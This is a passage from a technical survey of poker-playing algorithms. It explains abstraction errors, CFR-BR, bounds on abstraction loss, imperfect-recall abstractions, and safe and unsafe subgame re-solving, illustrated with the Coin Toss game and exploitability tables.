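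Another result from 2011 suggests that an exact solution of the abstract game is the wrong target. To get more aggressive play in a 2008 match against human professionals, the Alberta group had solved some altered versions of poker, including one that paid the winner of each hand 7% extra. The group expected the resulting strategies to be slightly more exploitable, but in the real game the strategies were slightly less exploitable than those from the unaltered abstractions. In a later test, a 4% bonus lowered exploitability from 267 to 261. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that the altered payoffs might hide some of the errors that abstraction introduces.

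### Solving against a best response

Refining a player's abstraction is always safe when the modelled opponent has none, but solving such a game takes too much memory. In limit hold'em, ordinary CFR would need 140 terabytes to store its data for an unabstracted opponent. The 2012 paper introduces CFR-BR (short for "best response"), an algorithm that solves the same game without storing the opponent's strategy.

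The algorithm depends on the idea of regret. A player's average regret after $T$ iterations is how much more that player could have earned per iteration by using the best single strategy throughout:

$$R_i^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma_i^t,\sigma_{-i}^t)\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i^t$ is player $i$'s strategy in iteration $t$ and $\sigma_{-i}^t$ is the opponent's. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players' regrets are at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ by deviating from the pair of average strategies. This bound holds however the players choose their strategies, so only one of them has to use CFR.

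In each iteration of CFR-BR, the program finds the opponent's best response, without any abstraction, to player 1's current strategy. It then uses CFR to update player 1's strategy within player 1's abstraction. The opponent's regret can never be positive:

$$T R_2^T = \max_{\sigma_2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_2(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2') \le 0$$

The first sum is what the opponent could earn with one fixed strategy, and the second is what it earns by choosing the best reply each time, which must be at least as much. Player 1's regret shrinks at CFR's usual rate:

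$$R_1^T \le \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_1|\sqrt{|A_1|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_1|$ the number of player 1's information sets in the abstraction, and $|A_1|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Four times as many iterations halve the limit. Player 1's average strategy therefore approaches the best worst case that the abstraction allows.

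This basic version is still far too slow because it needs a full best response in every iteration. Johanson and colleagues sped it up by splitting the game into a trunk, which contains the early betting rounds, and the many subgames that follow. Each iteration deals one random set of public cards, computes the best response only in the subgame those cards lead to, uses that response for the update, and then discards it. An exact best response in the trunk would require values from every subgame, so there the opponent uses CFR instead. Johanson and colleagues proved that this hybrid opponent's regret also shrinks towards zero, with high probability.

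The length of the trunk determines how much memory the unabstracted opponent needs.

| Betting rounds in the trunk | Memory for the trunk | Memory for one subgame | Total on 48 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 KB | 1.18 GB | 56.6 GB |
| 2 | 936 MB | 2.74 MB | 1.07 GB |
| 3 | 360 GB | 6.5 KB | 360 GB |
| 4 (ordinary CFR) | 140 TB | – | 140 TB |

With a two-round trunk, the opponent fits into about a gigabyte, and this version also converged faster than the one-round version.

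CFR-BR avoids pathologies because its opponent is unabstracted. This also prevents overfitting, since progress in the solver is now the same as progress against a real best response. The theorem about refinement assumes perfect recall, but CFR-BR also produced good results with abstractions that lack it.

### What CFR-BR gains and what it costs

The first test of CFR-BR used a shortened hold'em game with two betting rounds and 94 million information sets, small enough for ordinary CFR to handle an unabstracted opponent. CFR-BR converged to the same exploitability as ordinary CFR in both abstractions tested. The next tests used full limit hold'em. The table gives exploitability in milliblinds per hand.

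| Game and player's abstraction | Information sets in the abstraction | CFR, both players abstracted | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em, 5 groups | 1,790 | 144 | 81 |
| Two-round hold'em, 570 groups, drops history | 41,000 | 103 | 25 |
| Limit hold'em, 10 groups per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| Limit hold'em, 9,000 groups, drops history | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Limit hold'em, Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

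The ten-group abstraction could express a strategy with an exploitability of 93, but CFR produced one with an exploitability of 305. At least 212 of that therefore came from solving against a restricted opponent rather than from the coarseness of the player's own view. The choice of opponent also mattered more than a large difference in size. With CFR-BR, both 57-million-set abstractions gave better worst cases than CFR had achieved with one a hundred times larger. Even an abstraction with two groups of hands per round, whose strategy fits on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 218, lower than that of five of the seven competition programs from 2010.

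Because CFR-BR finds the best strategy in an abstraction, it can also measure how good the abstraction is. Three ten-group abstractions that differed only in how they ranked hands had exploitabilities ranging from 87 to 107. A comparison using ordinary CFR could not separate such differences from luck in which equilibrium the solver reached.

The safer strategies did worse in ordinary matches. Against the CFR strategy from the same abstraction, the CFR-BR strategies lost 24 to 26 milliblinds per hand with ten groups and 17 to 19 with 9,000. An equilibrium strategy of the abstract game at least ties with any other strategy in that abstraction. CFR-BR gives up some of this performance to protect against replies that exist only outside the abstraction. The CFR strategies also lost less to Hyperborean 2011, even though one might expect CFR-BR's protection to help against an opponent with a finer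 abstraction.

The trade therefore gives up about 20 milliblinds per hand against these opponents to gain more than 200 in the worst case. That looks poor in a competition where nobody tries to find weaknesses, but very good against an opponent who can study the strategy at length.

### Bounds on what an abstraction can lose

CFR-BR needs access to the full game, and the designer has to solve an abstraction to learn how good it is. A loss bound would instead give an upper limit on the damage that could result from differences between the situations the abstraction merges.

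Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, prove such a bound for abstractions that merge information sets. It requires the merged information sets to have matching structures. For any two of them, there must be a way to pair up the final outcomes that can follow. As the abstract game represents them, paired outcomes must involve the same actions by the other players throughout the game, and the same actions by the player concerned from the merged point onwards. Payoffs and probabilities may differ, and three terms measure by how much:

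- The reward error $\epsilon^R(s)$ is the difference in payoff between paired outcomes that can follow situation $s$. It is an average over chance events and a maximum over the players' choices.
- The transition error $\epsilon^0(s)$ is the difference in the probabilities of later chance events, multiplied by the largest payoff that can follow.
- The distribution error $\epsilon^D$ covers differences in how likely each situation is within the two information sets, again multiplied by the largest payoff.

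If $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium of the abstract game, then player $i$ can gain at most $\varepsilon_i$ by deviating from it in the full game, where

$$\varepsilon_i = \max_{\vec a}\sum_{j}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{D}^{\vec a,j}}\pi_{-i}(I)\,\max_{\breve I}\left[2\sum_{s\in I}\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(I)}\left(\epsilon^0_{I,\breve I}(s)+\epsilon^R_{I,\breve I}(s)\right)+\epsilon^D_{I,\breve I}\right]$$

The square bracket compares an information set $I$ with another, $\breve I$, from the same merged group, and the maximum in front of it picks the worst match. The fraction $\pi(s)/\pi(I)$ is the probability of being in situation $s$ once play has reached $I$. The factor 2 allows for two mistakes, since merging can make the chosen action look better than it is and a rejected action look worse. The weight $\pi_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that chance and the other players allow play to reach $I$. The sums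 add up the errors over every level $j$ where player $i$ acts and over $\mathcal{D}^{\vec a,j}$, the information sets that the player's plan $\vec a$ can reach at that level. The outermost maximum picks the plan with the largest total. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's strategy is then exploitable by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

Suppose a player acts four times in a row, and merged situations have identical probabilities but payoffs that differ by up to one chip. The bound is then $2 \times 4 \times 1 = 8$ chips. The real loss may be much smaller, because it can reach 8 chips only if every error pushes the player in the wrong direction.

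The bound is still much tighter than an earlier one by Lanctot and colleagues, which grew with the total number of information sets and used the largest payoff difference at any outcome. By that measure, a pair of aces is as different from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because either swap changes the winner against at least one opposing hand. The newer bound averages over chance, which makes aces and kings much more alike than aces and twos.

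Kroer and Sandholm calculated the bound for die-roll poker, a small game where each player rolls two private dice, with a round of betting after each roll. They merged situations only at the bottom level of the game, which has 36 information sets, and chose the groups to minimize the bound. With one or two groups, the bound was larger than the biggest payoff in the game, so it guaranteed nothing. It took eight groups to guarantee a better result than always folding. With eleven groups the bound was zero, so the guarantee became useful only when the abstraction was within three groups of losing nothing. Merging at several levels would add more error.

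In a variant with correlated dice, the bound was of the same order of magnitude as the measured loss, but elsewhere the reported gap was up to two orders of magnitude. Choosing the best abstraction by this standard is also NP-complete, even with a single player and two levels of play, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The structural conditions are a bigger problem. Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, acknowledge that the best abstraction algorithms used in practice do not meet them. They also give an example of what can happen when the conditions are not met. Chance picks one of four deals with equal probability. Player 1 sees the deal and can either end the game for a payoff close to zero or make player 2 guess heads or tails, for a gain or loss of 1. Player 2 sees only whether the deal came from the first pair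 or the second. In each pair, heads is correct for one deal and tails for the other.

Player 2's two information sets have the same payoffs, so merging them produces no payoff error. In one equilibrium of the merged game, player 2 guesses at random, and player 1 allows the guess only for the heads deal in the first pair and the tails deal in the second. In the full game, player 2 knows which pair the deal came from, so player 1's decision to allow a guess reveals the deal, and player 2 can guess correctly every time. A guess takes place in half of all games, so player 2 could gain about 1/2 per game by deviating, despite the absence of payoff error in the merge.

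The same paper gives an exact formula for the loss that does not need this condition and also covers approximate equilibria, which are what solvers usually produce. The formula depends on the solver's strategy and a best response to it in the full game, and a designer who has both can already measure exploitability directly. A bound computed in advance does not rule out pathologies either, because exploitability can rise after a refinement and still be below the bound.

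### Abstractions that forget

Perfect recall takes a lot of memory. A program that sorts hands into ten groups in each of four rounds, and remembers every earlier group, must distinguish 10,000 sequences by the last round. If it forgets the earlier groups, it can use about the same memory to sort the final hands into 9,000 groups. Of the two abstractions with 57 million information sets, one keeps the earlier groups and the other drops them. With CFR-BR, the one that drops them produced the less exploitable strategy, at 61 compared with 93. The two also measure similarity between hands differently, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference.

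An abstraction has imperfect recall if it makes players forget information they had earlier. Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium, and finding one is computationally hard in general. The algorithms in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) start with a very coarse abstraction and restore information while solving it, so there is no need to decide in advance what can safely be forgotten. One of them compares the solver's progress with the rate that theory guarantees for the original game. If progress is slower, the abstraction must be missing important information, and the algorithm splits some of the merged information sets. The algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game. In the most favourable experiments, the final abstraction had 0.9% as many information sets as the original.

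Programs for large poker games have usually relied on abstractions fixed in advance, and many of these discard all information from earlier rounds. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu and colleagues calculated how much this loses. They counted the kinds of hand that a program can tell apart in limit hold'em if it uses only the present and future chances of winning, tying and losing, then counted again with the same information from earlier rounds included. The lossless column gives the count when only hands that are equivalent by suit are merged.

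| Betting round | Lossless | History kept | History discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,241,210 | 1,137,132 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 42,040,233 | 2,337,912 |
| Last | 2,428,287,420 | 638,585,633 | 20,687 |

Players learn more as a hand goes on, but an abstraction without history distinguishes fewer hands in the last round than in the second. Once all the cards are out, it can distinguish hands only by how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands would win, tie or lose, and very many hands give the same three counts. The counts also give equal weight to every opposing hand, although the hands are rarely equally likely after three rounds of betting.

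The researchers proved that several standard grouping algorithms cannot make finer distinctions than those in the right-hand column, however much memory they have. They say DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus used one of these algorithms. The limit does not apply to Hyperborean 2011, a strong program that used 840,000 groups in the last round and so must have distinguished hands by more than these counts.

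The coarsest of the three groupings compared in Numeral211 hold'em discards history, and it produced the most exploitable strategies. The middle one keeps history, and its strategies came very close to those from the finest, which is lossless. But the middle grouping also has thirteen times as many groups as the coarsest, so the comparison did not settle whether keeping history helped or having more groups did.

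In *KrwEmd*, Fu and colleagues separated the two explanations by holding the number of groups fixed. Their algorithm describes each hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and in every earlier one. It measures how much probability would have to move between these outcomes to make two hands' chances match, counting a move from loss to win twice as much as one from loss to tie. It groups hands that need little movement. When the groupings with and without history both had 3,957 groups in the last round, the strategies that used history were less exploitable under all four ways of weighting the rounds.

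The advantage remained when the later rounds had about a tenth as many groups and the algorithm was compared with two standard ones. The best results came from weighting the current round much more heavily than earlier ones, in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so history is useful but recent information is worth more.

These experiments also reproduced the overfitting seen in limit hold'em. When both players were abstracted and each method used as many groups as it could distinguish, overfitting was significant only for the abstraction that discarded history. With the smaller number of groups, it appeared under every algorithm, including the one that used history. Fu and colleagues expect keeping history to help in full-size hold'em too, but there they have counted the lost distinctions without measuring exploitability.

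## Re-solving the part of the game that has been reached

A blueprint has to cover the whole game, so a designer can give each part only limited detail. But any single hand follows one path through the game. By the time the last shared card appears, most of the situations the blueprint covers can no longer occur, so a program that uses subgame solving can model the remaining ones in much more detail.

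Chess and Go programs have always worked roughly like this. Both players can see the whole position, so a program needs to consider only what can follow from it. In poker, the opponent's hand is hidden, so a subgame starts from many possible situations at once, and the best way to play it can depend on payoffs in parts of the game that play never reached.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a small game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, and can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns player 1 an average of 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses heads or tails. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives player 1 1 point and is never a good choice.

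Let $h$ be the probability that player 2 guesses heads, and suppose that player 2 never forfeits. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of $1 - 2h$ with heads and $2h - 1$ with tails. Player 1 compares each of these with the proceeds of selling, so a best response earns

$$V(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.5,\ 1-2h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(-0.5,\ 2h-1)$$

Player 1's lowest possible average is 0, at $h = 1/4$, where player 1 gains nothing by playing on instead of selling. Player 2 cannot push it lower, because player 1 can always sell and average 0. Always guessing heads would give player 1 an average of 0.75, and always guessing tails would give 0.25.

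If heads and tails swap their sale values, the best $h$ becomes 3/4. Nothing inside the guessing subgame has changed, so player 2 cannot find the right answer by studying the subgame alone. (One passage in the paper gives 3/4 for the original sale values too, but this is a misprint, since it would let player 1 average 0.5.)

Brown and Sandholm then suppose that a program has a poor blueprint for this game. In the blueprint, player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Against this player 2, playing on is worth 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails, so player 1 does best to sell heads and play on with tails, for an average of 0.5. Since the value of the game is 0, player 2's blueprint has an exploitability of 0.5. The methods below are all attempts to improve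 that blueprint by changing only how player 2 guesses.

### Unsafe solving

The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. In Coin Toss, the probability of heads once player 1 has played on is then

$$\frac{3/4}{3/4 + 1/2} = 0.6$$

A solver that treats this probability as fixed will always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling when the coin lands heads and playing on when it lands tails, for an average payoff of 0.75. Re-solving has made player 2's worst case 50% worse than under the blueprint.

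The program would calculate an improvement, with player 2's average payoff against the blueprint's player 1 rising from about −0.06 to 0.19. The calculation is correct for that opponent, but a real player 1 can sell and play on at rates different from the blueprint's, and player 2 would still observe only that player 1 had played on. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving.

Re-solving can fail even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) show this in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 moves first, in secret. Every reply by player 2 averages 0 against player 1's equilibrium strategy, so a solver that takes that strategy as given can return any reply, including always playing rock. If it returns always rock, the combined strategy loses every round to an opponent who switches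 to paper, even though the solver made no error.

Even a nearly perfect blueprint can lead the solver to a strategy that is easy to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a matching game in which player 1 earns 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose heads two-thirds of the time. If player 1 believes that player 2 chooses heads even slightly more often than that, the best reply is always heads. If player 1 believes the probability is 0.67, switching from the equilibrium strategy to always heads raises player 1's expected payoff by about 0.003. It also lowers the worst-case payoff from 2/3 to 0, because player 2 can switch to tails.

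Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that unsafe solving works if the opponent can punish any bad strategy by changing only their play inside the subgame. More exactly, suppose every strategy with an exploitability above $\varepsilon$ in the full game also has an exploitability above $\delta$ within the subgame. Then a solution within $\delta$ of equilibrium in the subgame is within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in the full game. For example, if player 1 openly picks one of many separate games and the two then play it, a program can safely solve that game alone. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 has no moves left when the subgame begins, so they can't punish a bad strategy there.

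Ganzfried and Sandholm used unsafe solving anyway because of its practical advantages. A program that waits until the last betting round to solve it can group hands by how they do against the cards the opponent is likely to hold, given the betting, instead of against a random hand. It can also solve the abstracted subgame exactly. In no-limit hold'em, their program played significantly better with this method against the strongest entrants from the 2013 computer poker competition.

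### Resolving

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found a way to re-solve a subgame without making any assumption about how the opponent reached it. Their method uses counterfactual values. A counterfactual value is what a player would expect to earn at an information set if that player had steered play towards it. In Brown and Sandholm's notation, slightly simplified, player 1's counterfactual value at information set $I$ is

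$$v_1(I) = \frac{\sum_{s \in I} \pi_{-1}(s)\, u_1(s)}{\sum_{s \in I} \pi_{-1}(s)}$$

where $u_1(s)$ is player 1's expected payoff from situation $s$ onwards, and $\pi_{-1}(s)$ is the probability that chance and player 2 allow play to reach $s$. Player 1's own earlier choices do not enter into it, so the value stays meaningful even if player 1 has departed from the blueprint.

These values reveal the weakness in rock-paper-scissors. If player 2 mixes the three moves evenly, player 1's counterfactual values after rock, paper and scissors are all 0. If player 2 always plays rock, they are 0, 1 and −1. Player 1's average under the old strategy is still 0, but player 1 could gain by switching to paper, which has a value of 1.

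Burch and colleagues prove that re-solving cannot increase exploitability if it raises none of the opponent's counterfactual values at the start of the subgame. All these values assume that the opponent plays a best response from that point on. The proof works backwards from the subgame. The player's strategy is unchanged outside the subgame, so every information set that cannot lead to the subgame keeps its old value. At an earlier information set, the opponent's value is the highest value among the available actions, and each action's value is an average of later values. If none of those later values has risen, the opponent's value at that information set cannot rise either. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that a best response earns no more overall than it did before.

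Burch and colleagues meet this condition by letting the opponent choose, just before the subgame, whether to enter it or to opt out and collect the counterfactual value that a best response would have earned against the blueprint. Chance selects the starting situation, using probabilities that leave out the opponent's earlier choices.

In an equilibrium of this modified game, the opponent gets at least the opt-out payoff, because opting out is always possible. The opponent cannot get more, because the player could repeat the blueprint. Entering the subgame is therefore worth no more to the opponent than it was before. Researchers call this method Resolving, and call any method safe if it guarantees a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint.

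In Coin Toss, the opt-out payoffs are 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. If player 2 never forfeits, the conditions are

$$1 - 2h \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2h - 1 \le 0.5$$

so $h$ can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Player 1's best response then earns between 0.25 and 0.5. The blueprint also meets the conditions, so the solver may return it unchanged, pointless forfeits included. Brown and Sandholm note that Resolving was not originally meant to improve a strategy. It let a program save memory by storing only the values at the start of each subgame and rebuilding the strategy when needed.

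Burch and colleagues compared Resolving with unsafe solving in Leduc hold'em. They took an almost exact equilibrium, deleted the strategy for everything after the first betting round, and rebuilt it from the stored values. As the solver ran longer, exploitability approached zero with Resolving but levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand with unsafe solving, even though the strategy for the first round was still almost perfect.

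Burch and colleagues then started from an abstraction-based strategy with an exploitability of 0.382 chips per hand. Resolving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while with unsafe solving it was 0.39. But against the original strategy, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than resolving did. They would consider using unsafe solving if they had reliable information about how the opponent had played earlier in the hand.

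### Maxmargin and gifts

Resolving only prevents the opponent's values from rising. Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed pushing them down as far as possible. The margin at an information set is the amount by which re-solving lowers the opponent's value there, and their method, Maxmargin, makes the smallest margin as large as it can. As Schmid describes it, the solver keeps the conditions that Resolving imposes, adds the same margin $m$ to each, and maximises $m$:

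$$v^{\text{new}}(I) + m \le v^{\text{blueprint}}(I) \quad \text{for every } I \text{ at the start of the subgame}$$

If every best response reaches the subgame through an information set with a positive margin, the new strategy is less exploitable than the blueprint.

In Coin Toss, the margins are $2h - 1$ with heads and $1.5 - 2h$ with tails. They are equal at $h = 5/8$, where both are 0.25. Player 1 then averages 0.375, which is better for player 2 than the blueprint's 0.5 but still well above the optimum of 0.

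Maxmargin misses the optimum because it tries to make playing on less attractive with heads as well as with tails. With heads, player 1 can already sell for 0.5, while playing on is worth only 0 against the blueprint, so lowering that value further doesn't help player 2. Player 2 could instead guess tails more often, which would let the value of playing on with heads rise to 0.5 without giving player 1 a reason to play on.

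Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. It is the amount an opponent gives up by taking an action that leads into the subgame when a better one was available. Their method, Reach subgame solving, adds the gift to the opt-out payoff. They combine the method with Resolving and with Maxmargin.

The program can't safely count every gift. Selling might lead to a subgame of its own, and if the program re-solved that subgame too, the value of selling could drop from 0.5 to 0.25, removing part of the gift. The safe version therefore counts an alternative only if it ends the game at once, so that no later re-solving can change its value.

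A program could also use the same gift more than once. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public chance event leads to one of two identical guessing subgames. A program that re-solved only one of them could let the value of entering it with heads rise to 1. Play reaches that subgame only half the time, so playing on with heads would be worth 0.5 overall, no more than selling. But if the program did the same in the other subgame, playing on would be worth 1, and player 1 would stop selling. In any one hand the program re-solves only the subgame that is reached, but the opponent's best response depends on what the program would do in both, so the program has to divide the gift between them.

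If selling ends the game, the gift in Coin Toss is 0.5 with heads and 0 with tails, which makes both opt-out payoffs 0.5. Brown and Sandholm do not work out Reach-Maxmargin for this case, but their formulas give margins of $2h - 0.5$ and $1.5 - 2h$. The margins are equal at $h = 1/2$, where player 1 averages 0.25.

| Player 2's strategy | Probability of guessing heads | Value of playing on with heads | Value of playing on with tails | Player 1's best-response average |
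|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimum | 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

### Estimated values

The safe methods compare the new strategy with the blueprint, so their targets are poor when the blueprint is poor. Brown and Sandholm suggest instead using as the target an estimate of what the opponent would earn if the player used the best possible strategy in every subgame. In Coin Toss, the correct values are 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. When these are the opt-out payoffs, only the optimum, $h = 1/4$, meets the conditions.

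A program has to estimate these values, because with the exact values it would hardly need an abstraction. Brown and Sandholm found that a coarse abstraction can estimate values well even when its strategies are poor. In a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, they solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. A best response could beat its strategies by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one seat and 21 thousandths in the other. Yet the abstraction's estimate of player 2's expected winnings under perfect play was 35 thousandths, close to the correct figure of about 37.

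Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the new strategy will be no worse than the blueprint. In its place, Brown and Sandholm prove a bound for games in which all actions are public. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy the player could reach by changing only the subgames, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error in any of the estimates. Maxmargin with these estimates then produces a strategy $\sigma'$ for which

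$$\exp(\sigma') \le \exp(\sigma^*) + 2\Delta$$

where $\exp$ stands for exploitability. The two $\Delta$s come from two steps. No estimate is more than $\Delta$ below the correct value, so $\sigma^*$ itself would have a margin of at least $-\Delta$ everywhere. Maxmargin finds the largest possible minimum margin, so its strategy also keeps the opponent's values within $\Delta$ of the estimates or lower. The estimates may in turn be up to $\Delta$ too high. The opponent's values can therefore exceed those under $\sigma^*$ by at most $2\Delta$. Averages and maxima preserve this limit all the way back to the start of the game, so it does not grow with the number of subgames.

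For example, suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are 0.4 with heads and −0.4 with tails, each wrong by 0.1. Maxmargin then gives $h = 0.3$, and player 1's best response averages 0.05, which is below the bound of 0.2.

Even when the estimates are good, a solver can go wrong by treating them as exact. Brown and Sandholm describe a subgame in which the estimates for two information sets are 1 and 10. One strategy holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A safe method chooses the first because the second exceeds one target by 0.01, although the estimate could easily be wrong by more than that. They replace each opt-out payoff with a random value spread around the estimate, which the opponent sees and the player does not. The solver is then less likely to give up a large improvement to meet one uncertain target exactly.

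### Results in shortened hold'em

Brown and Sandholm compared these methods in two shortened forms of no-limit hold'em. Flop hold'em stops after the second betting round, and turn hold'em stops after the third. In each, they abstracted the cards only in the final round, sorting hands into between 200 and 30,000 buckets. Lossless merging would leave about 1.3 million kinds of hand in flop hold'em and 55 million in turn hold'em. They re-solved the game from the start of the final round and measured exploitability with no card abstraction.

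The table shows results for the larger of two versions of flop hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last four rows use Resolving with estimated values.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
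| Estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimates with random spread | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| The same, with gifts divided | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |
| The same, with gifts not divided | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

With 200 or 2,000 buckets, unsafe solving removed more than three-quarters of the blueprint's exploitability and did far better than any safe method. With 30,000 buckets, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint, while the best method reduced exploitability to about a fifth of the blueprint's. Moving from 2,000 buckets to 30,000 would therefore have improved the blueprint by a factor of four, but with unsafe solving the final strategy would have been ten times worse than it was with 2,000.

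In the other games, unsafe solving did well throughout.

| Method | Small flop, 200 | Small flop, 2,000 | Small flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 2,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 14.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 17.8 | 5.4 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
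| Reach-Maxmargin | 29.9 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
| Estimates, random spread, gifts not divided | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

Unsafe solving beat Resolving, Maxmargin and Reach-Maxmargin in eight of the nine tests, and in two of those eight it beat every other method as well. Brown and Sandholm report the one failure as an example of unsafe solving's variability and do not explain it. The quality of the blueprint cannot fully explain the failure, because unsafe solving had its best result with the least exploitable of the nine blueprints, the one for small flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets.

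This makes a good record on similar problems weak evidence that a local refinement is sound. Someone who had tested unsafe solving on the large flop game with the two coarser blueprints would have had good reason to expect another large improvement with the third. The program's own calculations would not have revealed the problem either, because the program calculates as if the blueprint described earlier play correctly. Anyone who refines part of a plan needs either to limit what the change can do to the rest of the plan, as Resolving does, or to measure the worst case of the combined plan. These games were small enough for that measurement, but full-size no-limit hold'em is not.

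The refinement is more dangerous when earlier play can change in response to it. In Coin Toss, always guessing heads works well while player 1 keeps playing on at the assumed rates, but very badly once player 1 notices and changes them.

The methods with the lowest exploitability in the large flop game also lack the strict guarantee. Using estimates can in principle make a strategy worse than the blueprint, and Brown and Sandholm weakened the theoretical guarantee further when they stopped dividing the gifts among subgames. Flop hold'em has 1,755 distinct flops, the three shared cards that start the final round, and dividing each gift safely among the subgames that follow leaves much of it unused. Multiplying the divided gifts by 1,755 reduced exploitability in all nine tests, but in one flop game, multiplying them by 100,000 gave worse results than ignoring the gifts. The strongest method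 with the full guarantee, Reach-Maxmargin with divided gifts, had an exploitability of 18.8 in the large game with 30,000 buckets. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used techniques from this work and extended them to bets that its blueprint had left out.

### Safe strategies that are still weak

A safe method can fail to improve a very poor blueprint. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) give the example of a blueprint that always plays rock, in the version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent moves first in secret. The opponent's values are 0 after rock, 1 after paper and −1 after scissors. The value after scissors stays at −1 only if the player always plays rock, so both Resolving and Maxmargin return the blueprint unchanged. Mixing the three moves evenly would raise that value to 0. This would not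 make the worst case any worse, because the opponent could already earn 1 with paper, but it would violate the safety conditions.

Safe strategies for the same subgame can also differ widely, because the equilibria of the modified game all give the opponent the same payoff in that game but can give different payoffs in the full game. In Coin Toss, Resolving may return a strategy that gives up 0.5 or one that gives up 0.25, while Maxmargin's strategy gives up 0.375. Kubíček and colleagues prove that Maxmargin is not strictly better than Resolving, although researchers had generally thought it was, and that Maxmargin sometimes rules out every optimal strategy when Resolving does not.

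They propose using the blueprint's beliefs only to choose among safe strategies. The solver assumes that the opponent enters the subgame from every starting information set with at least a tiny probability, in proportion to how often the blueprint would lead there. The safety conditions still hold as that probability shrinks towards zero. In Coin Toss, this would move player 2 towards guessing heads, as unsafe solving does, but only as far as $h = 3/4$. Player 1 would then average 0.5, so misleading beliefs would leave the result the same as under the blueprint.

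The beliefs should usually help more than that. Kubíček and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em and two other small games, with 45 blueprints for each game. Unsafe solving did well from poor blueprints but lost its advantage as the blueprints improved. Re-solving that used the blueprint's beliefs to choose among safe strategies performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping the guarantee, and it sometimes cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary safe solving. Kubíček and colleagues left full-size Texas hold'em for later work.

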